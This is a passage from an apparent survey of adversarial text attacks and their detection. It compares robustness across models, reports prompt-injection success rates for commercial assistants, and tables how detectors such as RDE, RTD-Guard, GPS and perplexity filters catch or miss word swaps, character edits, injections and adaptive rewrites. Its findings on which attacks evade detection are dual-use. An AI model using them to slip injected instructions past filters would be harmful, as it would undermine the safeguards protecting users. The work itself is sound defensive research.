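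| Attack | Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | Partisan news | 47% | 20% | 34% | 5% |
| | Propaganda | 72% | 64% | 38% | 29% |
| | False claims | 64% | 27% | 8% | 3% |
| | Rumours | 91% | 56% | 35% | 31% |
| BERT-ATTACK (words) | Partisan news | 96% | 95% | 95% | 55% |
| | Propaganda | 94% | 79% | 85% | 78% |
| | False claims | 85% | 62% | 76% | 80% |
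| | Rumours | 95% | 69% | 93% | 100% |

Gemma 7B was much more robust than BERT to character edits on all four tasks. DeepWordBug's edits are meant to turn an important word into one that is unfamiliar to the model. Larger models were trained on far more text with typing errors, which may be why the attack works less well on them.

Against word swaps, Gemma 7B did much better than BERT on partisan news, about as well on propaganda, and worse on false claims and rumours. On false claims, the best attack's BODEGA score was 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT (0.52 versus 0.41). This score multiplies three quantities for each text: whether the label changed (1 or 0), how similar the meaning is to the original, and how similar the spelling is.

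Gemma 7B resisted other word-swapping attacks on the same false claims better than BERT did. TextFooler, the synonym attack from the far-boundary experiments, fooled Gemma 7B 40% of the time and BERT 49% of the time. But an attacker can choose the most effective method, so security should be judged by the best attack. By that standard, Gemma 7B was weaker than BERT on false claims but stronger on partisan news, where the best attack scored 0.31 against Gemma 7B and 0.57 against BERT. Attacks on partisan news also needed more queries against Gemma 7B, about 2,300 per text compared with 750 for BERT.

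Some of Gemma's apparent failures may be correct responses to edits that changed the text's meaning. Przybyła and colleagues examined 80 of the highest-scoring attacks on the BiLSTM by hand, 20 for each task. They judged that the edits had substantially changed the meaning of 8 rumours, 5 false claims, 1 news article and none of the propaganda sentences. Rumours and false claims are also the two tasks on which BERT-ATTACK did better against Gemma 7B than against BERT. If an edit changes a name or a number in a claim, a model that compares the claim closely with the evidence ought to change its answer, but the benchmark would count that as a successful attack. Nobody checked the attacks on Gemma by hand, so the share of such cases among them is unknown.

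The benchmark also included a 2018 program that paraphrases whole sentences. Its rewrites changed Gemma 7B's label for every false claim tested, but their average similarity in meaning to the originals was only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since these are mostly failed paraphrases, the result provides almost no evidence about how Gemma would handle a good one.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

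Howe and colleagues found that larger models are sometimes more robust, while Przybyła and colleagues found that newer and larger models are often less robust. In both studies, size helped on some tasks and not on others, so the findings conflict less than these summaries suggest. Three differences between the studies explain much of the remaining disagreement.

Some attacks added a string to the text, which a model can resist by ignoring the part that makes no sense. Others replaced a word in the middle of a sentence with a plausible alternative. Ignoring nonsensical text does not help against these attacks, because the model has to read the altered sentence to classify it.

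The Pythia models differ from one another almost only in size, whereas Gemma differs from BERT in size, design, training data and fine-tuning method. Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's parameters, but for Gemma they trained only a small set of added parameters and stored the model at reduced numerical precision. Any of these differences could affect robustness, so the comparison with BERT does not show that size made Gemma vulnerable.

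Finally, a long review or news article usually expresses its attitude in many places, so changing a few words leaves most of the evidence intact, whereas a claim about a single fact can depend on one word. This difference could explain why the largest models did best on reviews and partisan news, but neither study tested that explanation directly.

Both studies are limited because their label-flipping attacks targeted only models fine-tuned for one task. Such a model may learn to rely on words that happened to predict the label in its training data. A chat model that classifies from a written description of the task has had no such training. Sultana and colleagues found that simple edits succeeded at most 1.15% of the time against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B used this way. Word swaps on Gemma always had a far higher success rate, which suggests that the method of classification matters at least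 as much as the number of parameters.

### Attackers who adapt

Simple edits have low success rates, but a careful search can find character changes that work even when most do not. Charmer, a method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues published in 2024, searches for the most damaging character changes instead of applying a fixed kind of typing error. It succeeded against both BERT and Llama 2. Llama-2-chat dates from 2023, so this result is no guide to current models.

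Huertas-García and colleagues found that disguised spelling lowered the performance of three designs of language model. Training on disguised text restored most of the lost performance. This defence suits disguised spelling because there are a limited number of ways to disguise a word and keep it readable.

Rewriting text gives an attacker many more options. The CAMOUFLAGE study (2025) tested attacks on systems that check claims against retrieved evidence. Against one of these systems, older attacks succeeded at most 1.16% of the time, while an attack that rewrote the claims and adapted to the system's responses succeeded 19.95% of the time. Testing only the older attacks would have made the system seem almost immune.

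The system still resisted four out of five adaptive attacks. But a low attack success rate for any strong model could likewise be due to the attacks having been developed for weaker models. Ruling that out would require testing the strong model with an attack designed against it.

### Prompt injection in current models

System cards report large improvements against prompt injection over the past year, but they also show that attacks succeed much more often when they can be repeated. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded against the Anthropic model 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

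If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The measured rates are lower, and much lower at 100 attempts, probably because attacks succeeded within a few attempts in some scenarios and failed all 100 times in others. The average success rate therefore understates the risk in the first group of scenarios and overstates it in the second.

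The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the success rate over 200 attempts was still 57.1%. The model was the same in both settings, so neither setting's results measure its robustness in general.

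Later models resisted attacks better. The next table shows how often attacks succeeded within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's tests for two pairs of models. The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
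| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

Each developer cut the rate by roughly two thirds. The rows are less useful for comparing the developers, since the two sets of tests may not have contained the same attacks. The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If those were a random sample of the scenarios an agent might meet, the true share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

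Greater general ability probably doesn't explain most of this progress. Attacks succeeded up to 63% of the time against Opus 4.5, but up to 92% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which were leading models of the same period. OpenAI attributes Astra's gains to adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for injections that work. Howe and colleagues tested this approach on a small scale, and the same question about unfamiliar attacks applies here.

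On OpenAI's internal tests of planted instructions, which also use GPT-Red, 0.21% of attacks succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor. That is about an 18-fold drop, while the drop on Gray Swan's attacks was about threefold. The difference is partly due to scoring, since OpenAI's test averages over single attacks and Gray Swan's counts whether any of 15 attempts succeeds. Still, the earlier transfer experiments suggest that gains should be larger on the kind of attack used in training.

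In its work on jailbreaks, OpenAI tested Astra against attackers not used in training. Half of the prompts in a fixed set came from such an attacker program, and Astra refused at high rates across the set. In a harder test, a different group of attackers, also not used in training, could read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. Astra again improved on earlier models. However, the fixed set favours Astra in one respect, because the attackers wrote its prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. A fair comparison would also include prompts written to defeat Astra.

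Models can rank differently on single prompts than in longer conversations. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco, tested commercial models both ways and found a different order in each. How the attack reaches the model also matters. GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

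A newer and more capable model can be easier to attack than the one it replaces, just as some of the larger Pythia models were easier to attack than smaller ones on Spam. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline. The analysis also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

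Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but he would still not rely on it where an attack could cause irreversible damage. Commenting on a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, he notes that someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed. If all the attempts were alike, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05%, but only for further attempts of the same kind.

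### Longer reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In principle, this gives a model time to notice that an instruction in a web page did not come from the user, or that an odd word does not change a review's meaning. Howe and colleagues cite Zaremba and colleagues (2025), whose work suggests that using more computation when a model answers can reliably improve robustness.

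The published figures for Claude Opus 4.8, however, suggest that it resisted attacks slightly better with reasoning off. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that 31.5% rate for the model with reasoning on and safeguards off. Safeguards reduced the rate to 0.5%. When Anthropic also turned reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

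The difference between 0.5% and zero is too small to show that reasoning does harm. The test could not have shown much benefit either, because almost no attacks succeeded with safeguards in place. A comparison without safeguards would be more informative, since about a third of the attacks succeeded in that setting. Reasoning alone did not make Opus 4.8 robust, since those attacks succeeded with reasoning on.

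The evidence may be mixed partly because reasoning helps only if the model can tell what it is supposed to do. Longer reasoning will probably help a model work out the intended word behind a misspelling, but it may only give the model more time to act on a planted instruction that fits the document. This is a conjecture, because no experiment described here varied the length of reasoning separately for each kind of attack.

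### Which attacks strength helps against

A stronger model helps most against edits that damage the surface of a text, such as misspellings. A larger model is usually better at recognising a misspelled word, and the attacker cannot damage the word much further without making it unreadable to people too. Charmer's success against Llama 2 shows that this protection was incomplete in 2024. But Gemma 7B was more robust than BERT to ordinary character edits on all four tasks, and Gemma 2B was more robust than BERT on every task except partisan news.

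Stronger language models resist word swaps better on some tasks but not on others. A plausible substitute introduces no error for a stronger model to correct, so robustness depends on whether the model's decision relies on that one word. Larger models can still rely on a single word, especially when fine-tuned on a narrow task.

Size gives unreliable protection against strings found by a search against the model itself. Adversarial training gives a great deal of protection, as long as the attack resembles those used in training. The same seems to hold for prompt injection, where developers have made their largest gains by training on attacks. Greater ability can also be a disadvantage against prompt injection, because a model that is better at following instructions may be better at following planted ones. In Pai's experiments, a Gemini model followed planted text more often than a smaller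 Llama model did. Howe and colleagues mention that jailbreaks that fill a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour often work better on larger models with room for longer prompts, since such models are better at learning from examples.

Evidence that stronger models are more robust is most limited for attacks that rewrite text fluently and adapt to the victim model. The rewritten text contains no errors to correct and no out-of-place string to ignore, and the attacker can also use a strong language model.

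If a stronger model is no longer fooled by misspellings, a larger share of the attacks that still succeed will be word swaps and rewritten passages, which leave fewer traces in the text for a detector to find. This selection effect could lower the detection rate even though fewer attacks succeed.

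## Experiments on detecting attacks against classical classifiers

Most published detectors for adversarial text have been tested on classical classifiers. These tests measure how well the detectors catch word swaps and misspellings, and some compare victim models of different strength in the same experiment.

The experiments attack a CNN and an LSTM, both trained from scratch, and four fine-tuned language models (BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa). IMDB film reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews are typically over 150 words long, AG News items about 44, and SST-2 sentences 16. Besides TextFooler, BAE, BERT-ATTACK and DeepWordBug, the experiments use two other attacks, PWWS, which takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and TF-adjusted, a version of TextFooler with much stricter limits on changes in meaning.

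The table lists what the main detectors need in order to judge a text of n words.

| Detector | What it measures | Access to the victim | Attacked examples needed beforehand | Victim runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Effect of replacing rare words | Confidence | Yes, to tune a threshold | 2 |
| RDE | How typical the internal features are | Internal features | No | 1 |
| WDR | Effect of deleting each word | Scores for the labels | Yes, to train a classifier | n + 1 |
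| MLMD | Effect of refilling each word | Predicted label | Yes, to choose a threshold | 3n + 1 |
| TextShield | Influence of each word on the label | Gradients | Yes, to train a classifier | Several, with gradients |
| GPS | Effect of masking words on the internal features | Gradients and internal features | Yes, to train a classifier | 21, one with gradients |
| RTD-Guard | Effect of masking out-of-place words | Confidence | No | 2 |

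A gradient here measures how much a small change in the numbers that represent a word affects the victim model's output. Only someone who runs the model can compute gradients or read internal features, so a customer of a commercial service could not use RDE, TextShield or GPS.

### Rare words and unusual features

Attacks that swap words often replace a common word with a rare synonym. FGWS (frequency-guided word substitution), which Mozes and colleagues published in 2021, tries to undo this:

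1. Find the words that are rare in the victim's training data.
2. Replace each with a more frequent synonym.
3. Flag the text if the victim's confidence in its original label drops by more than a set amount.

Yoo and colleagues tested FGWS on attacks against BERT on IMDB. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it detected 88.2% of PWWS attacks but only 62.1% of BAE attacks. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, suggest that FGWS does well on PWWS because both take their synonyms from WordNet. BAE's replacements come from a language model and need not be rare. FGWS is also unsuited to misspellings, because a misspelled word often has no synonyms to look up.

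RDE (robust density estimation), the detector of Yoo and colleagues, does not examine the words at all. It uses the features that the victim computes just before its final layer, which for BERT are 768 numbers per text. From the victim's own training texts, it learns what these features normally look like for each label. It then scores a new text by how probable its features z are for the label the victim chose:

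log p(z) = −½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + constant

Here μ is the average of the features for that label and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they vary together. The constant is the same for all texts with that label. A negative review that an attack has caused the classifier to label positive is therefore compared with ordinary positive reviews, and a low score means it does not resemble them.

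Estimating a covariance in 768 dimensions is unreliable, so RDE first compresses the features to 100 dimensions and leaves outliers out of the estimate. On SST-2, these two steps raised the detection rate for TextFooler attacks against BERT from 33.3% to 66.1%.

Yoo and colleagues also report how often each attack fooled BERT. Multiplying that rate by RDE's miss rate estimates how often an attack both fools BERT and escapes detection, again at a false-positive rate of 10%.

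| Dataset | Attack | Attack success rate | Detected by RDE | Undetected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 99% | 96.6% | 3% |
| | PWWS | 97% | 87.8% | 12% |
| | BAE | 64% | 93.8% | 4% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 81% | 95.8% | 3% |
| | PWWS | 57% | 88.7% | 6% |
| | BAE | 14% | 96.6% | 0.5% |
| SST-2 | TextFooler | 96% | 66.1% | 33% |
| | PWWS | 87% | 54.3% | 40% |
| | BAE | 61% | 48.0% | 32% |

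On long reviews and news items, RDE detects most of the attacks that fool BERT. On SST-2, roughly a third of all attempted attacks fool BERT and go undetected by RDE. Yoo and colleagues think the short sentences in SST-2 may be the reason, and every detector they tested did worse on that dataset. PWWS had the highest undetected success rate on all three datasets, although TextFooler fooled BERT more often.

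### Deleting and refilling words

WDR (word-level differential reaction), which Mosca and colleagues published in 2022, deletes one word at a time and records how much the victim classifier's scores change. As with masking, the changes should be larger for attacked texts. A small classifier, trained on attacked and clean examples, uses all of these changes to predict whether a text was attacked.

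Deleting a word leaves a gap, which makes even a clean text unnatural. MLMD (masked language model-based detection), the method of Zhang and colleagues, fills the gap again:

1. Mask one word of the text.
2. Use a language model to suggest three words that fit the gap.
3. Run the victim on the three resulting texts and count how many keep the original label.
4. Repeat for every word, then compute the share of refilled texts that kept the label:

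S = refilled texts with the original label ÷ 3n

S is close to 1 for clean texts and tends to be lower for attacked texts, because the language model replaces the attacker's words with more typical ones. If 30 of the 120 refilled versions of a 40-word news item changed label, S would be 0.75. The detector flags texts whose S falls below a threshold.

Most of the detection signal comes from masking. For TextFooler attacks on BERT with AG News, detection accuracy was 96.1% when the researchers left the masked words blank and 98.3% when they refilled them. Both MLMD and WDR require a lot of computation. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so MLMD has to run the victim model about 645 times to check it.

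### Choosing which words to mask

A detector can avoid most of these runs by masking only the suspicious words. GradMask, an earlier method, masks the one or two words with the largest gradients, which matter most for the victim's current label. Zhu and colleagues point out two weaknesses. First, the defender can only compute which words matter for the wrong label, while the attacker chose words that mattered for the correct one. Second, the most important words in a clean review carry its sentiment, so masking several of them can change the result and cause a false alarm.

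RTD-Guard looks for words that seem out of place instead. It relies on ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. Its developers trained it on text in which a second model had replaced about 15% of the tokens with plausible alternatives, and ELECTRA had to label each token as original or replaced. A word-swapping attack produces text of much the same kind, so Zhu and colleagues could use ELECTRA without further training. RTD-Guard has four steps:

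1. Run ELECTRA on the text to get, for every token, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. Run the victim on the original text and on the masked text, and compute S = (p − pₘ)², where p and pₘ are its confidence in the original label before and after masking.
4. Flag the text if S exceeds a threshold. The usual threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

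In one example, an attack made BERT label a sports story as science and technology with 63% confidence. After masking, BERT labelled it as sports with 98% confidence. In a clean text, the words that ELECTRA scores as least natural are mostly names, rare terms and connecting words, and masking these rarely changes the label.

The next table compares RTD-Guard with six other detectors on attacks against BERT. Each figure is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 10%, averaged over IMDB, AG News and Yelp.

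| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51.1% | 45.7% | 21.5% | 23.3% |
| Density without RDE's corrections | 66.2% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 64.4% |
| FGWS | 83.9% | 89.4% | 63.2% | 72.1% |
| RDE | 96.1% | 87.2% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| GradMask | 96.6% | 92.3% | 93.2% | 98.4% |
| WDR | 97.4% | 93.7% | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 98.8% |

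RTD-Guard had or tied for the best detection rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was TF-adjusted on IMDB, where its rate was 96.3% and RDE's was 98.7%. RTD-Guard took 35 seconds to process 2,444 news items, compared with 384 seconds for WDR and 9 for BERT with no detector.

Perplexity was already a weak detector of these attacks. It missed more than three quarters of the BAE attacks, although BAE changes only some of the words. The detectors that did well all use the victim model's response or its internal features, and RTD-Guard combines the model's response with a search for odd words.

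The test suits RTD-Guard particularly well because all four attacks replace individual words, and some of the replacements are very odd. For example, one attack replaced "chief" with a German word for "leader". Zhu and colleagues tested only one victim model, so their results cannot show how detection changes with the victim's strength.

### Measuring how far the internal representation moves

GPS (guided perturbation sensitivity), the detector of Tuck and Verma, also masks words, but it measures the effect inside the victim. It first runs the victim on the full text T and averages the final-layer representations of all tokens into one vector, e(T). It then ranks the words by their gradients and masks the top 20, one at a time. If ẽₖ is the vector of the text with word k masked, the sensitivity of that word is

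sₖ = 1 − (e(T) · ẽₖ) / (‖e(T)‖ ‖ẽₖ‖)

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 if masking the word leaves the vector's direction unchanged, and it grows with the angle. In Tuck and Verma's illustration, an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible" in a short film review. The word's sensitivity doubles from 0.014 to 0.028, although both words are common and mean nearly the same thing.

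Finally, GPS lists each word's sensitivity and importance in the order the words appear, with zeros for words it did not mask. A small neural network uses this list to classify the text as attacked or clean. For each combination of dataset, attack and victim model, Tuck and Verma trained and validated the network on 5,000 texts, half of them attacked.

Attacked texts were on average 1.89 times as sensitive as clean ones, but in about one experiment in nine they were no more sensitive. The average alone is also weak evidence of how accurate a detector will be. Masking random words gave almost the same ratio, yet GPS averaged only 77.5% accuracy with random words, compared with 88.5% with the words that had the largest gradients. Part of this gap arises because the random version has no importance scores to pass to the network.

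Tuck and Verma compared GPS with two other detectors that use gradients. The first, *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), uses four methods to compute how much each word influences the label. A separate network processes each set of influence scores, and a final layer combines the four outputs. The second, from Zheng and colleagues (2023), measures sharpness, which is how steeply the victim's loss (a measure of its error) can rise near the input. It searches for the small change that raises the loss most and flags texts for which the rise is large.

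The table gives detection accuracy on test sets of 1,000 texts, averaged over AG News, IMDB and Yelp.

| Attack | Victim | GPS | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK (words chosen to fit the context) | RoBERTa | 84.2% | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| | DeBERTa | 82.1% | 79.9% | 82.9% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | RoBERTa | 90.2% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| | DeBERTa | 88.7% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | RoBERTa | 92.7% | 85.7% | 87.1% |
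| | DeBERTa | 93.2% | 85.2% | 82.7% |
| All three | RoBERTa | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| | DeBERTa | 88.0% | 83.4% | 83.5% |

GPS's average accuracy was above 85%, consistent with Tuck and Verma's summary, but its accuracy was below 85% in 5 of the 18 combinations, all with BERT-ATTACK. The lowest was 75.5%, for BERT-ATTACK against DeBERTa on IMDB.

GPS can work with fewer than 20 masked words. With five, it kept over 98% of the performance it had with 50. Ranking words by gradient usually puts the altered ones near the top, at least when few words are altered. On Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, more than 80% of those words were among the 20 that GPS masked.

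### Which attacks are harder to detect

GPS detected words chosen to fit their context less accurately (83.2% on average) than character edits (92.9%). TextShield showed a smaller gap in the same direction (81.0% and 85.4%), and the sharpness detector was about equally accurate on both (85.1% and 84.9%). MLMD detected DeepWordBug's character edits less well than TextFooler's word substitutions with all four victim models on both AG News and IMDB, but it was not tested on BERT-ATTACK, which chooses words to fit their context.

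How hard an attack is to detect therefore depends on the detector as well as the attack. GPS detected word swaps more accurately when it ranked the altered words near the top. The rank correlation between its accuracy and how highly it ranked those words was 0.66 for BERT-ATTACK and 0.52 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug, which misspells words, the correlation was −0.10, so GPS apparently relies on something other than finding the misspelled words to detect those texts.

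An attack can fool a classifier more often without being harder to detect. Shen and colleagues found that TextFooler was the easiest to detect of their four word-level attacks, although it was among the most effective. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how close TextFooler's altered texts lie to the decision boundary.

Attacks that change whole sentences were harder to catch with every detector that Shen and colleagues tested. The table gives average F1 scores on AG News, IMDB and Yelp, with BERT as the victim model.

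| Attacks | TextShield | WDR | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word level (four attacks) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Character level (one attack) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Sentence level (two attacks) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On a balanced test set, a detector that flagged every text would also have an F1 of 0.67. The word-level scores for WDR and FGWS come from the papers that introduced them, so the drops for these two detectors are less certain than TextShield's. The sentence-level attacks date from 2019 and 2020 and are much cruder than a rewrite by a current chat model. The results still suggest that detectors developed for word swaps lose accuracy when an attack changes more of the sentence.

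### Comparing victims

In Tuck and Verma's comparison, all three detectors did worse on average when the victim model was DeBERTa than when it was RoBERTa, which is older and smaller. Detection fell by 1.0 percentage point for GPS, 1.5 for TextShield and 4.4 for the sharpness detector. This is the pattern we would expect if stronger victim models made attacks harder to detect.

The individual results are less consistent. GPS was more accurate with DeBERTa in five of the nine combinations of dataset and attack. Its average fell because of two results on IMDB, where accuracy dropped from 84.5% to 75.5% for BERT-ATTACK and from 91.9% to 85.9% for TextFooler. Without IMDB, GPS was slightly more accurate with DeBERTa (89.0%) than with RoBERTa (88.2%). The sharpness detector did worse with DeBERTa in all nine, though by no more than half a point on Yelp. With 1,000 texts per test, chance can easily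 produce differences of two or three points.

RDE's results don't clearly favor BERT or RoBERTa either. Over the 15 combinations that Yoo and colleagues tested, its average detection rate was 87.5% for attacks on BERT and 88.1% for attacks on RoBERTa. Detection was better with RoBERTa on SST-2 and, in most cases, on IMDB, but better with BERT on AG News and Yelp.

Whether attacks are easier to detect on BERT or RoBERTa can also depend on the attacker's effort. In another test on IMDB, Yoo and colleagues used far-boundary attacks with a confidence threshold of 90%. RDE's AUROC for TextFooler fell from 0.977 to 0.947 with BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 with RoBERTa, so attacks on RoBERTa went from slightly easier to detect than those on BERT to slightly harder. The same reversal occurred with PWWS.

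The biggest difference in strength is between networks trained from scratch and pretrained language models. Zhang and colleagues tested MLMD on both kinds, using 500 clean and 500 attacked texts for each combination. The table gives F1 scores.

| Victim | TextFooler, AG News | TextFooler, IMDB | DeepWordBug, AG News | DeepWordBug, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.972 | 0.929 | 0.957 | 0.908 |
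| LSTM | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.946 | 0.906 |
| BERT | 0.985 | 0.947 | 0.940 | 0.936 |
| ALBERT | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.895 |

TextFooler attacks on the two pretrained models were slightly easier to detect than those on the CNN and the LSTM. WDR showed the same pattern in these tests. With DeepWordBug, the ranking of the victim models by ease of detection differed between the two datasets. Attacks on stronger models were not consistently harder to detect.

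None of this is strong evidence about robust models. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are similar in size and design, and a larger or newer model does not necessarily resist attacks better, as the Pythia experiments showed. Neither victim is robust in absolute terms. Tuck and Verma note that word- and character-level attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time even against leading models of this type. If nearly every attack succeeds against both victims, the stronger one filters out very few attacks, so selection can hardly change the detection rate.

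### How the test sets affect the scores

Most of these test sets contain about as many attacked texts as clean ones, which makes a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Yoo and colleagues repeated some tests with the proportions that resulted from the attacks. TF-adjusted rarely succeeded, so on IMDB there were about nine clean reviews for every attacked one. RDE still detected 98.8% of the attacks on BERT, but its F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.74. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the nine clean reviews per attack produce almost one false alarm, so nearly half of the flagged reviews were clean.

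Another experiment added failed attacks to the test set. RDE's AUROC dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adjusted, which fail often. The drop is less serious than it seems because some failed attempts are almost identical to clean text, and missing them does little harm.

A trained detector may also learn to recognize the word replacements that one attack program tends to reuse. In *SEPP*, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2021) found that PWWS often repeats its replacements. On average, each replacement in one set of attacked texts also appeared in about 1,544 of the training texts. They trained large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another language model, to tell attacked from clean IMDB reviews from the text alone. For attacks on a CNN, these detectors were 93% to 95% accurate. When the researchers stopped PWWS from reusing replacements, accuracy fell to 50–51%, about chance.

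The training set had also shrunk, from 26,531 texts to 1,682, which probably explains part of the fall. But SEPP, the researchers' own detector, was trained on the same small set and was still 89.6% accurate, down from 96.3%. SEPP uses classifiers' outputs rather than the words of the text. It compares the victim classifier's confidence in its label with the confidence of four other classifiers and counts how many of them assign a different label. An attack designed for one model often fails against others, so a large disagreement suggests an attack.

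This comparison favours SEPP because the victim had classified every clean text correctly and every attacked text wrongly, so a detector that simply flagged the victim's mistakes would have scored perfectly. In use, SEPP would also flag mistakes on clean texts. It needs other classifiers that the attack does not fool, and these may be hard to find if the victim is already the most robust model available.

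## Experiments on detecting attacks against chat-tuned models

Customers of a commercial chat service cannot use detectors that need the victim model's internal features or gradients, but they can use two kinds that examine only the text. One computes the text's perplexity, and the other asks a language model whether the text looks like an attack.

Sultana and colleagues tested both kinds in November 2025. The models they attacked, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, date from 2024, so the attack success rates are a poor guide to current models. The detection results should stay relevant for longer, because they depend largely on how natural the attacking text is, and newer models write at least as naturally.

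### Success rates before detection

The tests used five datasets: 100 spam text messages (SMS Spam), 300 other spam messages (Spam Detection), 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments, and 100 blatantly false statements from LIAR, a collection of fact-checked political claims. In every test, the attacker tried to make the model label a harmful text as harmless.

Sultana and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. In PromptAttack, a language model makes simple edits to characters, words or sentences, following fixed instructions. They removed the filters that normally discard heavily altered texts, so the attack ran at full strength, but it almost never succeeded. CombinedAttack, from *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), injects instructions by joining several simpler injections. The third attack was adaptive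 rewriting, in which a language model rewords the text and revises it according to the victim model's answers. Static Deceptor gives the rewriting model the same general instructions for every text, while Dynamic Deceptor fits them to each text. The table gives success rates for CombinedAttack and Dynamic Deceptor.

| Dataset | Injection, Llama-3-70B | Injection, GPT-4o | Rewriting, Llama-3-70B | Rewriting, GPT-4o |
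|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS Spam | 38.1% | 0% | 63.5% | 51.5% |
| Hateful tweets | 100% | 2.2% | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Toxic comments | 44.0% | 0% | 86.0% | 75.0% |
| LIAR | 100% | 5.8% | 100% | 65.5% |
| Spam Detection | 67.3% | 0.7% | 61.3% | 47.4% |

Sultana and colleagues explain GPT-4o's resistance to injections by its training, which taught it to put the operator's instructions ahead of text from users. Size alone would not explain the resistance, because when Liu and colleagues tested ten models in 2023, larger ones tended to follow injections more often, and GPT-4 followed them most often.

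Rewriting attacks succeeded more often against Llama-3-70B than against GPT-4o when each model wrote the attacks on itself, but most of this difference came from which model wrote the attacks. When GPT-4o wrote the attacks on both models, they succeeded against Llama-3-70B 53.1% of the time on SMS Spam and 47.8% on Spam Detection, about as often as against GPT-4o. On the other three datasets, they succeeded less often against Llama-3-70B than against GPT-4o.

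### Perplexity filters

Sultana and colleagues computed perplexity with Llama-2-13B-chat, an older chat model. Following Liu and colleagues, they set the threshold so that at most 1% of clean texts from the same dataset exceeded it. The plain perplexity filter missed 77% to 100% of the successful rewritten texts, and the windowed version, which looks for short stretches of high perplexity, missed 98% to 100%.

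The plain filter did best on spam that Llama-3-70B had rewritten with Static Deceptor. Many of those texts were short fragments of the original message. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity because the model has little context for predicting each word, which may be why the filter caught some of them.

Against Llama-3-70B, the windowed filter missed only 7% of injections on Spam Detection and 38% on SMS Spam, but it missed all of them on the other three datasets, so injections were not reliably easier to catch. This is probably because the clean texts in those three datasets already contain strange passages, such as usernames and links in tweets or field names and numbers in LIAR records. The threshold must be high enough to let these passages through, and a command in plain English falls well below it.

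Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025) found in *UniGuardian* that an injection can even make a text look more ordinary. They appended a blunt command to half of the texts in three datasets and kept the attacks that worked. As a detector, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.28, so the clean text had the higher perplexity in more than 70% of random pairs of one clean and one attacked text.

The high miss rates for rewritten texts partly reflect the strict threshold. In the tests of Zhu and colleagues on BERT, perplexity detected 51.1% of TextFooler's word swaps and 21.5% of BAE's, but at a false-positive rate of 10%. A rough conversion to 1% is possible if the scores of clean and attacked texts, suitably rescaled, follow normal curves of equal width:

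Φ⁻¹(detection rate at 1%) = Φ⁻¹(detection rate at 10%) − 1.04

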